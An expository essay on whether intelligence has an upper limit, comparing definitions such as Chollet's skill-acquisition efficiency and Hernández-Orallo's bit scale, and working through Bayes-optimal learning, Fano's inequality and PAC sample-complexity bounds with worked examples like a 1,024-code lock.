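# Whether Intelligence Has an Upper Limit Under Different Definitions of It

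## What a limit on intelligence means and what a definition must fix first

People rank one another, animals and machines as more or less intelligent. An upper limit on intelligence would be a level that no possible system, evolved or engineered, could exceed. Whether such a limit exists matters for the intelligence explosion, a scenario the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn. A low limit would end that process early. But whether there is a limit depends on what "intelligence" means, and researchers use the word for several different quantities.

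Two current views differ on whether intelligence has an upper limit. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, asked for a definition that would let researchers compare AI systems with each other and with people. He has since called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", which means the ratio has an optimum. Towell quotes and disputes that post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, scores ability in bits on a scale from zero to infinity, so the score has no fixed maximum. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, and each further bit of difficulty on this scale doubles the search for a solution.

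Both may be right, because Chollet's ratio measures how much a system gets out of its experience, while Hernández-Orallo's bits measure how hard a problem it can solve. Similarly, an engine cannot do more work than the energy in its fuel allows, but this does not limit the total work it can do if it keeps getting more fuel.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) recounts how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap dealt with a mid-twentieth-century dispute over the meaning of "probability". Carnap found that most writers had one of two concepts in mind, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim or the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. Chen still hopes for a single definition of intelligence for people and machines, and after comparing six families of definitions prefers one that combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit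 from predictions. For the question of a limit, Carnap's approach of separating the concepts seems more useful, since two people who mean different quantities by "intelligence" can disagree about its limit without either being wrong.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter thought that many of these were equivalent despite their different wording, and they drew out a common core, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But small differences in wording can affect whether a definition implies an upper limit. The psychologist E. G. Boring equated intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure, and a test with finitely many questions has a top score. Ray Kurzweil's definition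 refers to the optimal use of limited resources, which implies that there is a best use. Marvin Minsky's refers only to solving hard problems, an ability with no evident upper limit as long as there are harder problems.

The debate about an intelligence explosion went on for decades without settling which of these was supposed to explode. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in a 2010 article that many cognitive capacities go together with intelligence, that these capacities might explode, and that intelligence might therefore explode too. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, mostly agreed but complained that the argument avoided the question of what intelligence is. That question remains unsettled. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes equations for the growth of a quantity A but concedes that it is "remarkably unclear" what A should represent.

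### The four parts of a measure

A definition of intelligence settles whether there is an upper limit only if it specifies which tasks count, how much weight each task carries, what scale is used for the results, and what resources the system may use. Multiplication is a simple enough skill to show the effect of each choice.

A definition of intelligence must specify the tasks, because they can determine whether there is a top score. A test of multiplying two-digit numbers has a top score of 8,100, one point for each ordered pair, and a pocket calculator can achieve it. If the factors can have any number of digits, and each solver is scored by the longest factors it can handle, there is no top score, because for every length there is a longer one.

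Weights can restore the ceiling without removing any tasks. Suppose problems with one-digit factors carry half of the total weight, those with two-digit factors a quarter, those with three-digit factors an eighth, and so on. These weights add up to 1, so no solver can score more than 1, and a solver that handles every length up to *n* digits scores 1 − 1/2ⁿ. At ten digits that score is already above 0.999, so the infinitely many harder problems together add less than 0.001. If each length carried one point instead, the same solver would score *n*, and scores would have no upper limit.

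Someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can bias the measure. Legg and Hutter's formal measure gives more weight to simpler environments, and Hibbard (2008) showed that the idealised computer that defines "simple" must be constrained for the measure to be unbiased.

The choice of scale alone can also determine whether there is a limit. A solver that gets 99 percent of its products right makes one mistake in every 100 problems on average, and a solver at 99.9 percent makes one in every 1,000. The second solver's share of right answers is less than one percentage point higher, and that share can't pass 100 percent. But it solves ten times as many problems per mistake, a measure with no upper limit. Ord makes this point with an engineer's measure, the mean time between failures, which goes to infinity as reliability reaches 100 percent.

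A definition must also say how it treats resources. With unlimited time and paper, the schoolbook method can multiply numbers of any length. With only 3,600 steps, it can multiply numbers of at most 60 digits, even if we count only the single-digit products, because two factors of *n* digits require *n*² of them. Better methods can handle longer numbers, but the answer has at least 2*n* − 1 digits, so if writing each digit takes a step, no method can handle factors of more than 1,800 digits. Only a larger allowance of steps would raise that limit. A definition like Chollet's divides by resources instead of capping them. Ord describes the measure as capability per unit of input, where the input may include training data, built-in knowledge, and computation.

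### Reached, approached or absent

The word "limit" covers cases that need separate names. A measure of intelligence may have a maximum that some system can reach. It may instead have a bound that scores can get arbitrarily close to but never reach, as with 1 − 1/2ⁿ above. Or it may have no bound, so that for any number, some possible system scores higher.

Hutter illustrates the difference with games. In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, programs easily learn perfect play by playing against themselves, and nobody can then behave more intelligently, however fast their computer. Chess also has perfect play, which a program could find by searching every line to the end of the game and picking the best. Hutter judges that search infeasible in practice, so programs can approach the bound but not reach it. He adds, however, that the universe may hold enough matter for a perfect chess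 player, though probably not for a perfect Go player. The real world is far richer than chess, and he thinks the scale of intelligence there may be unbounded. He admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous.

How much these distinctions mean depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale records only the ranking, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard rule that any strictly increasing change of the numbers preserves its meaning. For example, if each score *s* is relabelled as 1/(1 − *s*), the solver who scored 1 − 1/2ⁿ now scores 2ⁿ. The original scores approach 1 without reaching it, while the new scores have no upper bound, even though the ranking is the same and no solver has improved. A maximum that some system reaches survives every such relabelling, because that system still has the top score.

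So anyone who claims that intelligence has no bound, rather than a bound that systems approach forever, needs a reason to treat the size of the scores as meaningful, as well as their order. Hernández-Orallo offers one. He claims that his scale is a ratio scale, on which zero means none and twice the score means twice the quantity, and he ties each bit to a doubling of search. Other researchers doubt that test scores in general can support such an interpretation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the objection that when statisticians estimate a hidden ability from test answers, any change to the estimates that preserves their order fits the answers equally well.

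### Limits of logic and limits of physics

Both the rules of chess and the physical world can limit how well it is played. Under the rules, no strategy can beat perfect play, whatever the laws of physics. Constraints on matter, energy and time may also prevent any computer of feasible size from ever finding perfect play.

Limits of the first kind apply even to a mind with unlimited computing power. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts about the world, could lose a game that favours the other side, and might be unable to solve some prediction problems in chaotic systems. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average, and a faster computer would not help because the limit is one of information.

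The other limits on Ord's list depend on circumstances. Some are limits on resources, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's some 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow. Others are limits of a particular technology. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computation. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. The first system in the chain may also have a flaw that stops the ascent before it reaches any of these limits. Ord warns that writers on the intelligence explosion sometimes tacitly assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. A process that stopped at a lower limit would produce a much less capable system.

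A physical limit can still be very far above what computers can do today. Hutter expects physics to rule out infinite computation in finite time, but he thinks present computers are so far below the physical maximum that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would change the world almost beyond recognition.

A measure can also have one kind of limit without the other. Hernández-Orallo's scale has no logical maximum, because harder problems always exist. But the general search method behind the scale needs twice as many steps for each extra bit of difficulty. A machine that relies on this method and is limited to 2¹⁰⁰ steps can count on solving problems of up to about 100 bits, and a million times as many steps would add only about 20 more. Better knowledge of where to search would let the machine solve harder problems in the same number of steps, but that number would still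 be finite.

### Terms for stating a limit

Most of the exact results about ceilings use a handful of concepts from decision theory and information theory.

An *agent* is a system that acts, and its *environment* is everything it acts on and gets observations and rewards from. In tic-tac-toe, one player is the agent, and the board and the opponent are its environment. An agent that moves first has nine possible actions on its opening move, and the reward might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

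A *prior* is the set of weights that a learner gives to the possibilities before it sees any data. Suppose a bag holds three fair coins and one with heads on both sides, and someone draws a coin without looking. The sensible prior gives the two-headed coin a weight of ¼. If the drawn coin is flipped and lands heads, that weight rises to ⅖, because a two-headed coin was twice as likely as a fair one to produce that result. The learner needed some weights to start from, and a learner with a different prior would have reached different weights after the same flip.

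*Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome. It equals the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict. Entropy also limits how accurate predictions can be. If a forecaster's loss on each toss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual result, its average loss on the second coin can't fall below about 0.47 bits.

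The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. Unlike entropy, which applies to a range of possible outcomes, it applies to a single object. For example, a Python instruction of 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits a character, prints a string of a million digits in which 0 and 1 alternate. Most strings of that length have no such short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the reference machine can change the complexity of every object, by up to the length of a program that translates between the two machines. No general method computes Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a shorter program lowers the estimate, but no procedure can confirm in every case that nothing shorter exists.

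### The lock

Applying definitions of intelligence to the same small problem lets us compare them even when they address different things. A lock has a hidden code, one of 1,024 equally likely codes. An agent may ask yes/no questions about the code, such as whether it is in the first half of the list of possible codes, and always gets a true answer. The agent then has one attempt to open the lock.

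The agent's environment is the lock, its observations are the answers, and its reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it stays shut. The correct prior gives each code a weight of 1/1,024. If the owner favored birthdays, the prior would be uneven and the problem would be a different one. The resources are the questions the agent may ask and the time and memory it has for thinking about the answers.

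The quantity to measure is still undecided. It could be the number of questions the agent needs before it can open the lock reliably, or the probability it assigns to the true code. It could be just how often the lock opens, or how unlikely an open lock would have been without the agent, which is close to what *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed to count in bits. It could also be how the agent compares with a person given the same lock. For each measure, one can then ask what score no agent could exceed, and whether any agent could reach it.

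## Intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills

A program that stores the right move for every tic-tac-toe position plays the game perfectly. But it has learned nothing, because its programmer supplied every move, and it can't play any other game. Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill, either by building in knowledge or by supplying enough training data. A high score at one task is therefore poor evidence that the system is good at learning.

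Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill. If two systems reach the same skill, the more intelligent one is the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience. The task must also require something the training did not cover. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's page about the tests that grew out of his paper, shortens the definition to skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks. Chollet thinks people are good learners in this sense. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that we are born with very little knowledge of the world but can learn very efficiently and adapt to things we have never seen.

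### The 2019 formula

Chollet separates the learner from the program it produces. During training, a system works through examples of a task and gets feedback. It then writes a program, which is evaluated on new situations. Skill is the program's score, while intelligence is a property of the system that wrote the program.

In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is the average, over all tasks in a chosen set, of

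ω × θ × Σ *p*(C) × GD / (P + E)

This definition requires choosing a set of tasks, called the *scope*. It also requires choosing, for each task, the level of skill θ that counts as sufficient and a weight ω that makes skill at different tasks comparable.

C is a *curriculum*, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. A good teacher can get a pupil to the same level with fewer examples than a bad teacher needs, so the result depends on the curriculum as well as the learner. The formula therefore adds up the results for all curricula that bring the system to sufficient skill, weighting each by its probability *p*(C).

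The remaining three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, written here as K. Let S be the shortest program that reaches skill θ, and let K(S | X) be the number of bits needed to produce S given X. This number is close to zero if X contains everything about S, and about K(S) if X is irrelevant.

*Generalization difficulty* is GD = K(S | S′) / K(S), where S′ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Suppose every training example multiplies a number by 2 and the evaluation asks for products of any two numbers. The shortest program that fits the examples just doubles its input, which helps little with 7 × 8, so GD is high. If the shortest program for the examples also solves the evaluation, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system does.

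*Priors*, P = [K(S) − K(S | system at the start)] / K(S), are the share of the solution that the system has before training. Chollet uses the word more broadly than statisticians usually do, to cover any relevant knowledge in the system as well as the weights it gives to different possibilities.

*Experience*, E, is the relevant information that the system receives in training. The amount received at step *t* is K(S | system at *t*) − K(S | system and data at *t*), the number of bits the new data supply towards the solution that the system lacked. E is the sum of these amounts over all steps, divided by K(S). Irrelevant examples add nothing to E, and neither do examples that the system has already fully absorbed. But if the system loses a fact and receives it again in later data, the fact counts twice.

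Nobody can calculate the score exactly for a real system, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexities. The formula also doesn't penalize computation, so a system can process each example for any length of time without lowering its score.

### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long and two systems, Ann and Bob, each start with 50 of those bits. Both must reach a skill of 0.9. The weight ω is 1, and the generalization difficulty is 0.4. Each system has only one possible curriculum.

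Ann sees the examples once and keeps everything relevant in them. She receives the 50 bits she lacked, so her experience is 0.5. Her score is 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.36.

Bob sees the same examples but retains only 10 new bits each time, so he needs five passes through them. If each pass counts as one step, he receives 50 bits he lacks on the first pass, then 40, 30, 20 and 10. These total 150 bits, so his experience is 1.5 and his score is 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.18. Ann and Bob would score the same on a test of skill alone, but Ann is twice as intelligent at this task by Chollet's measure.

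### The claim that efficiency has an optimum

In 2019, Chollet described intelligence as the rate of converting information about some situations into skill in others. In posts from March 2026, he claimed that this rate has an "optimality bound". *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, an article on the economics blog Noahpinion, quotes those posts more fully than Towell does. Chollet objects to treating intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height, which would allow a future AI to have an IQ of 10,000. He compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", where further polishing makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical.

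The posts also claim that individual smart people are not quite at the bound, which implies that they are fairly close to it. The 2019 paper is more cautious, and says there is no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper limit. The posts add that machines will have advantages besides intelligence, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but that people can get most of these from external tools. Towell disputes this, and argues that the bound itself is relative to a particular range of problems.

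Chollet has also opposed the comparison with height on different grounds. In *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, an interview clip from AI Podcast, he argued that intelligence arises from a brain, a body and an environment together, so if someone improved only the brain, another part of the system would become the bottleneck. This argument is about how much a mind can achieve in its circumstances, and would apply even if brains could improve forever. The 2026 claim is stronger because it puts a limit on the learner itself.

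Defining intelligence as a ratio doesn't imply that it has a maximum. Speed is the ratio of distance to time, but its limit comes from physics rather than from that definition. Chollet's claim holds only if something stops the ratio from rising beyond some point.

### Whether the formula has a ceiling

Generalization difficulty and priors are defined to lie between 0 and 1, but the formula has no upper limit arithmetically, because the notation allows the denominator, P + E, to get close to zero. At P + E = 0.01, the ratio would be 100 times the generalization difficulty.

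But a learner with so little prior knowledge and experience would need another source for the rest of its solution. At the start, it lacks a share 1 − P of the solution. Suppose that it updates itself by a fixed rule, which takes its present state and the new data and returns its next state. Such a rule can add no more information about the solution than the few bits it takes to write the rule down. So if the learner ends up with the whole of S, the data must have supplied what was missing. Apart from small corrections, E is then at least 1 − P, so P + E is at least 1.

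This puts a ceiling on the score. The ratio GD / (P + E) can't exceed GD, which can't exceed 1, so no task can contribute more than ω × θ. In the example above, nobody could beat Ann's 0.36, because she never had to be told anything twice and so had no waste to remove. This fits the picture of the ball quite well. Bob could double his score by wasting less of what he sees.

The argument has two gaps. First, a system can guess a solution that neither its priors nor its data contained. With no priors and no experience, the denominator would be zero and the score undefined, unless we count the lucky guess as knowledge the system started with. Second, the formula measures information about the *shortest* solution, while the system only has to find one that works. Two programs can reach the same skill by different methods, and a system that finds the longer one may have little information about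 the shorter one. P + E could then fall below 1 without any luck. So the formula as Chollet wrote it doesn't guarantee a bound, although one follows if the system works by a fixed rule and finds the shortest solution.

Where the bound holds, it comes from the information available to the learner. Noahpinion gives a similar reason for expecting intelligence to reach a limit: even a model with infinite computing power could extract only as much information as the data contain. More data may not help much either, because in a chaotic system the smallest error in measuring the present grows into a large error in predicting the future. When the possible tasks and their probabilities are specified, mathematicians can prove without relying on Chollet's formula that a best learner exists. Towell takes the optimum to be Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable predictor that considers every computable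 explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight.

The ceiling is awkward for Chollet's own purpose because a system can match Ann's score without learning anything. A third system, whose developer has built in all 100 bits of the solution, has priors of 1 and experience of 0, because the examples contain nothing it lacks. On the same examples it also scores 0.9 × 0.4 / (1 + 0) = 0.36. The formula counts a bit from the developer and a bit from the data equally, so it penalizes waste but doesn't favor learning over built-in knowledge. ARC Prize's phrase "unknown tasks" solves this problem, since a developer can't build in the solution to a task he doesn't know about.

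### Ten questions for the lock

The example of the lock with 1,024 equally likely codes shows where the ceiling comes from, without using Kolmogorov complexity. Each question has two possible answers, so *k* questions can produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers. If two codes produce the same sequence, the agent can't tell them apart. Nine questions give at most 512 sequences, so an agent that stops there will open the lock at most half the time. To be certain of the code, it needs at least ten questions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

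Ten questions are also enough. The agent can ask whether the code is in the first half of the list, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. The list shrinks from 1,024 codes to 512, then 256, and after the tenth answer one code is left.

For an agent that always opens the lock, we can define efficiency as ten divided by the largest number of questions it may need. The maximum is 1, which an agent reaches by halving the list with each question. An agent that forgets every other answer needs 20 questions, for an efficiency of 0.5. One that asks about the codes one at a time may need 1,023 questions, for an efficiency of about 0.01. It will sometimes finish after one question, but any method that always identifies the code needs at least ten questions on average.

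Gains near the optimum are marginal here. An agent that improves from 1,023 questions to 11 saves 1,012. It can then save only one more, because no agent, however intelligent, can reliably open the lock with nine.

An agent that already knows the code is in the first half of the list needs to ask for only nine bits, so its efficiency would appear to be 10/9. This is why Chollet counts priors. The agent started with one bit of the solution and asked for nine more, so the total is still ten.

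Chollet's measure of experience, E, counts relevant bits rather than questions, and most answers to the agent that tries codes one at a time contain very little information. The first "no" rules out one code in 1,024, which is worth about 0.0014 bits. By the time this agent knows the code, its answers have given it ten bits in total. If we ignore the small corrections in Kolmogorov complexity, its P + E is 1, the same as for the agent that halves the list. So the two would count as equally efficient under the formula, although one may need a hundred times as many questions. Efficiency has a ceiling under either count, but the agent that tries codes one at a time reaches it only when we count bits. For an agent that has to choose its own questions, counting questions seems closer to what most people mean by learning efficiently.

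### What efficiency leaves open

A limit on efficiency doesn't limit what a system can learn. Finding a lock's code takes 20 yes-or-no questions if there are 1,048,576 possible codes, and 100 if there are 2¹⁰⁰. An agent that halves the list of possible codes with each question has an efficiency of 1 on every such lock. If it gets enough memory to handle ever larger locks, it can open more of them while its efficiency stays at 1.

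The choice of scope can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent has perfect efficiency but can't open locks with more than 1,024 possible codes, while another can open a lock of any size but needs 20% more questions than the minimum. On the small lock, the first agent scores higher, 1 to 0.83. If the scope includes enough larger locks, the second scores higher, because the first fails on all of them. Chollet's definition requires the evaluator to name a scope, but it doesn't determine which scope is right or whether it should be finite.

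The definition also leaves open how much skill the system eventually reaches. To compare systems, Chollet recommends fixing a level of skill and measuring how efficiently each system reaches it. At a threshold of 90 percent, a system that can never exceed 90 percent can tie with one that would go on to reach 99.9 percent. He gives a second version of the formula, which replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can achieve at each task. In that version, the score has a ceiling only if the scale for skill has one. On a scale with no top, such as the length of the numbers a system can multiply, the score can keep rising even if the system converts its experience into skill no more efficiently.

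## Why no learner can beat the Bayes-optimal one

Statisticians need only a prior over the possible tasks and a way of scoring mistakes to prove that a best learner exists, meaning one that no other learner outperforms on average.

Someone draws a coin from the bag of three fair coins and one two-headed coin, flips it twice, and asks an observer which kind it is. The two flips have four possible results, and the observer can give either of two answers to each, so there are 16 strategies. The best is to answer "two-headed" after two heads and "fair" after anything else. It fails only when a fair coin lands heads twice, which has a probability of ¾ × ¼ = 3/16. Answering "fair" after two heads would raise the error rate to 4/16, and answering "two-headed" after a tail would always be wrong. A far more intelligent observer would still have to choose among these 16 strategies, so it couldn't be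 right more often.

### The proof

The winning strategy uses a general method. A learner starts with a prior and updates it on the data to get new weights, called the *posterior*. After two heads, for example, the two-headed coin has a posterior weight of 4/7. The learner then gives the answer with the lowest expected loss under the posterior, where the *loss* is a number that measures how bad each mistake is. A learner that does this for all possible data is Bayes-optimal.

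Hoff (2013), in *Bayes estimators*, proves in a few lines that no rule has a lower average loss. The average loss of any rule is a sum over all the data sets that the learner might see, and each data set contributes

(probability of the data) × (expected loss of the rule's answer, given the data)

The first factor is the same for every rule because it depends only on the prior and on how the tasks produce data. The second depends only on the answer to that one data set, so a learner can minimize the sum by minimizing each term separately.

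The proof doesn't depend on how a learner arrives at its answers. For each data set, the Bayes-optimal learner already gives an answer with the lowest possible expected loss, so no rival can beat it, even with a better design and unlimited computing power. Choosing among answers at random doesn't help either, because the average of several expected losses is never below the smallest of them.

Hoff warns that a Bayes-optimal rule may not exist or may not be unique. There is always a best answer when there are finitely many to choose from, but when there are infinitely many, each may be slightly worse than another, so learners can approach the lowest loss without reaching it.

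This result holds only on average. An observer who always answers "fair" is never wrong about fair coins, so he beats the Bayes-optimal learner whenever a fair coin lands heads twice. But he is always wrong when the coin is two-headed, which happens on one draw in four.

### What ten flips can reveal

Suppose now that the prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a coin's probability of heads. *Some Further Notes on Bayesian Statistics* traces this uniform prior to Laplace in 1774, or to Bayes a decade earlier. The learner sees *n* flips and estimates the probability of heads, and its loss is its squared error.

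For this loss, the best estimate is the average of the possible values, weighted by the posterior. After *x* heads in *n* flips it equals (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as if the learner had seen one more head and one more tail than it did. Kandasamy, Li and Tang (2024), in *Average Risk and Minimax Optimality*, give the average loss of the best estimate for a whole family of priors. For the uniform prior, their formula reduces to

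1 / (6(*n* + 2))

The square root of this number is a typical error, about 0.12 after 10 flips and 0.04 after 98. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,665 flips, and reducing it to 0.001 takes more than 166,000.

Anyone who can add and divide can calculate (*x* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and so can learn as well from these flips as any possible mind. A vastly cleverer observer of the same ten flips would also have a typical error of 0.12. The plain share of heads, *x*/*n*, is a cruder estimate but not much worse. Its average loss is 1/(6*n*), so it takes twelve flips to match the Bayes-optimal estimate after ten.

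A similar limit holds without assuming the uniform prior or any other. A rule's loss on its worst coin can't be lower than its average loss under any prior, and that average can't be lower than the Bayes-optimal loss for the same prior. Choosing the prior that makes the problem hardest shows that every rule has an average squared error of at least 1/(4(√*n* + 1)²) on some coin. After ten flips, this is again a typical error of about 0.12.

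### How much data any learner needs

For most problems nobody has an exact formula like the one for the coin, but there are general lower bounds on how much data a learner needs. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) applies one of the oldest tools for deriving these bounds, Fano's inequality, to problems from medical testing to regression. The argument depends on how many bits of information the data contain about the unknown quantity. Processing the data cannot increase that number, so if it is too small, every method will often fail.

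By Fano's inequality, a learner that has to identify one of *M* equally likely possibilities from yes/no answers, with an error probability of at most δ, needs at least (1 − δ) log₂ *M* − 1 answers. For the lock with 1,024 codes and an error probability of 0.1, that makes eight. Counting the possible sequences of answers gives a stricter minimum of ten, but Fano's inequality is more useful when the answers are unreliable. If each answer is independently false with a probability of 0.11, it provides at most about half a bit of information, and Fano's minimum doubles from eight to 16. This holds even if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers.

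Another bound applies to classification, where a learner sees random examples with the correct labels and must then label new cases. Theorists usually require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate is at most ε, whichever rule in a given class is the true one and however the cases are distributed. The number of examples needed depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, *d*, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane, for example, have a VC dimension of 3. They can separate three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't separate any four points in all sixteen ways.

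*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) quotes a 1989 lower bound of (*d* − 1)/(32ε) on the number of examples a learner needs, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of rules being learned and ε is the allowed error rate. The bound holds if ε is at most 1/8 and δ, the allowed probability of exceeding that error rate, is at most 1/100. The class of rules that compare a weighted sum of 1,000 features with a cutoff, where the weights and cutoff are adjustable, has a VC dimension of 1,001. Any learner for this class therefore needs at least 3,125 examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 1 percent with 99 percent confidence.

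*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a construction that shows where such a bound comes from. Suppose one common kind of case makes up 96 percent of the total, 1,000 rare kinds share the other 4 percent equally, and knowing one kind's label doesn't help predict another's. Among 3,125 examples, only about 125 will be rare, so the learner has never seen at least about 875 of the rare kinds and can only guess their labels. It gets half of those wrong on average, for an error rate of at least about 1.75 percent. More computation wouldn't lower that rate, because the examples don't contain the missing labels.

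For decades, the best general guarantees exceeded the lower bound on the number of examples by a logarithmic factor. Hanneke removed that factor with an algorithm that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes their majority vote. The number of examples it needs matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so no future algorithm that meets this guarantee for every rule and every distribution can reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

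If no rule in the class is perfect, ε can be defined as the learner's error beyond that of the best rule. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the number of examples needed then grows in general in proportion to *d*/ε², so halving the excess error takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. But all these bounds are for the worst case. A learner with a good prior, which gives some rules a much higher probability than others, may need far fewer examples for the tasks it actually encounters.

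### Choosing the examples

The limits on learning from random examples don't apply to a learner that can choose its own examples. Suppose all ropes of a certain make snap at the same load, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 kg. An engineer wants to know that load to within 1 kg and has plenty of ropes to test.

If she tests random loads, she learns only from the heaviest load that held and the lightest one that snapped a rope. After *n* tests, the average gap between them is 2,000/(*n* + 2) kg. It takes 998 tests to bring that average down to 2 kg, and the middle of a 2 kg gap is within 1 kg of the true value. A guarantee requires more tests than that. Hanneke quotes another lower bound, (1 − ε)/ε × ln(1/δ), which implies that a learner needs at least about 4,600 random examples to be 99 percent sure of an error rate of at most 0.001 under the least favorable distribution.

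If the engineer chooses the loads, she can start at 500 kg, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the remaining range. Nine tests narrow it to less than 2 kg. No method can guarantee this with eight tests because, as with the lock, they allow at most 2⁸ = 256 different estimates. If each estimate covers 2 kg, together they cover only 512 of the 1,000 kg.

The difference grows with the precision required. To find the load to within 0.1 kg, the engineer needs nearly 10,000 random tests but only 13 chosen ones. Much of the advantage comes from using earlier results to choose the next load. If she had to fix all the loads in advance, the best plan would be an evenly spaced grid, which would need 499 tests for a precision of 1 kg.

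A teacher who already knew the breaking load could cut the number of tests to two, by showing the engineer one rope that holds at 1 kg below that load and another that snaps at 1 kg above it. This is why Chollet's formula includes the curriculum. The engineer makes perfect use of her data whether she needs 998 tests, nine or two. So a system that can't improve on the Bayes-optimal use of given data may still learn a hundred times faster by getting better data. The gain depends on the problem, and for the coin there is none, because there is only one way to flip it and every flip is equally informative.

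### Learning while acting

The engineer only had to keep the number of tests low, but an agent that collects rewards while it learns often has to give some up to get information. Leike (2016) writes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that exploration forfeits rewards the agent could have now, and is dangerous because it may lead into traps from which the agent can't recover.

An agent has ten plays to divide between two slot machines. Machine A always pays 0.6. Machine B always pays either 1 or nothing, and the agent's prior gives each possibility a probability of ½. A single play of B is worth 0.5 on average, less than a play of A, but it reveals which kind of machine B is. If the agent tries B first, it gets 10 in total if B pays, or 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 if B doesn't and it switches to A, for an average of 7.7. If it plays only A, it gets 6.

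No strategy can average more than 7.7. An agent told about B in advance would average 8, collecting 10 half the time and 6 the other half. The difference of 0.3 is what an agent loses by having to find out about B for itself, and intelligence can't reduce it. With only one play left, the agent couldn't use what it learned about B, so it should choose A.

The proof for single answers extends to such problems. A strategy specifies an action for each possible history of actions and results, and the best strategy can be found by working backwards from the last play. Hutter (2012) describes the general method in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. If the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, it can use decision theory to choose its actions. If it doesn't, it can plan for a weighted mixture of candidate environments instead.

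Even the best agent may do very badly in a particular environment. Suppose an agent faces two identical doors, one of which leads to a reward at every later step and the other to a room without rewards or exits. Every agent, including the best one, will choose the wrong door half the time.

Where agents can always recover from their mistakes, the losses from having to learn matter less in the long run. Leike cites a result for a standard class of such environments, in which a known algorithm's total shortfall against the best possible strategy grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If the number of steps increases a hundredfold, the bound on the total shortfall rises about tenfold, so the bound on the shortfall per step falls by about 90%.

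### The price of a wrong prior

No learner can beat the Bayes-optimal one on average over tasks drawn from its prior. If the tasks' actual probabilities differ from that prior, a learner with a better prior can beat it.

Suppose the coins in the earlier example come from a mint whose coins have heads probabilities clustered around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An observer who knows this has a typical error of about 0.048 after ten flips. An observer who uses the uniform prior on the same coins has a typical error of about 0.13, because he takes seven heads in ten as a sign of a biased coin when it is probably chance. The first observer's error is smaller because he knows more about the mint, not because he reasons better about the flips.

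In prediction, a learner can limit the damage by spreading its weight over many hypotheses. Suppose its forecast is a mixture of several hypotheses, and the true one has a prior weight of *w*. The probability that the mixture gives to any sequence of outcomes is a sum to which the true hypothesis contributes *w* times its own probability. All other contributions are zero or positive, so

mixture's probability ≥ *w* × true hypothesis's probability

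If the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened, then on any sequence of any length, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, where *w* is the true hypothesis's weight in the mixture. With *w* = 1/1,000, the excess is at most about 10 bits, or 0.00001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. Halving *w* adds one bit to the limit.

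In the bag of four coins, the two-headed one has a weight of ¼, so a forecaster who watches it land heads forever loses at most 2 bits in total. With the uniform prior over all possible coins, no single bias has a positive weight, and the maximum loss grows slowly with the number of flips. It is at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits after *n* flips, or about 10 bits after 1,000.

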